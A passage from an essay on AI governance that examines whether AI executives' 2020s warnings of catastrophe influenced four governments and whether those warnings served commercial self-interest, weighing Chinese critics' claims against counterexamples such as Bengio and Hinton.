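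These four cases are a weak basis for any general rule. They differ in wealth, political system and distance from the frontier, and several explanations can fit so few examples. They also aren't independent, because Altman and Amodei spoke to leaders in both London and Washington, Altman also argued with Brussels, and Britain hosted the other three governments at Bletchley. The cases are better described as one wave of warnings that reached four governments in the same year. A fairer test would need countries that the same executives did not visit.

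### Whether the warnings were self-interested

Many Chinese commentators say that American laboratories warn of catastrophe to protect their position. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, calls the September proposals for a slowdown an attempt to maintain market dominance, and points out that the same companies were buying more computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. In Hong Kong, Gong said that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests.

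The charge has some merit. A licence for advanced models would burden a small rival more than OpenAI, and warning that a product is powerful also advertises the product. The companies have also not pushed consistently for restraint. In 2025 OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Abiri argues that companies use such claims to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also presents the race story as serving particular interests and damaging safety policy in both countries.

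Self-interest cannot explain where the worry came from, though. Legg and Altman voiced it before they had a market to protect. Yoshua Bengio shares it but does not run a large AI company, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly to speak freely. If the laboratories had simply wanted regulation to keep rivals out, OpenAI would have had little reason to threaten to leave Europe over it. More likely, the founders believed the warnings and their companies then favoured the rules that suited them. Altman says that slowing development in late 2026 caused a real competitive disadvantage, but outsiders cannot easily check how large it was.

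Chinese companies had commercial interests too. Baidu won early approval in a crowded market, and a strict capability test might have kept out many of its competitors. If companies warned of catastrophe mainly to shut out rivals, Baidu had a good reason to do the same. It did not, either because its managers did not think of it or because they expected the state to use such a rule against Baidu as well.

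A speaker's motives are a reason to check a warning, but not to reject it. For example, Britain's institute can test whether a model finds software flaws, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain by saying that it does. The same applies to reassurances, such as those from Xu of Huawei and Tang of Zhipu.
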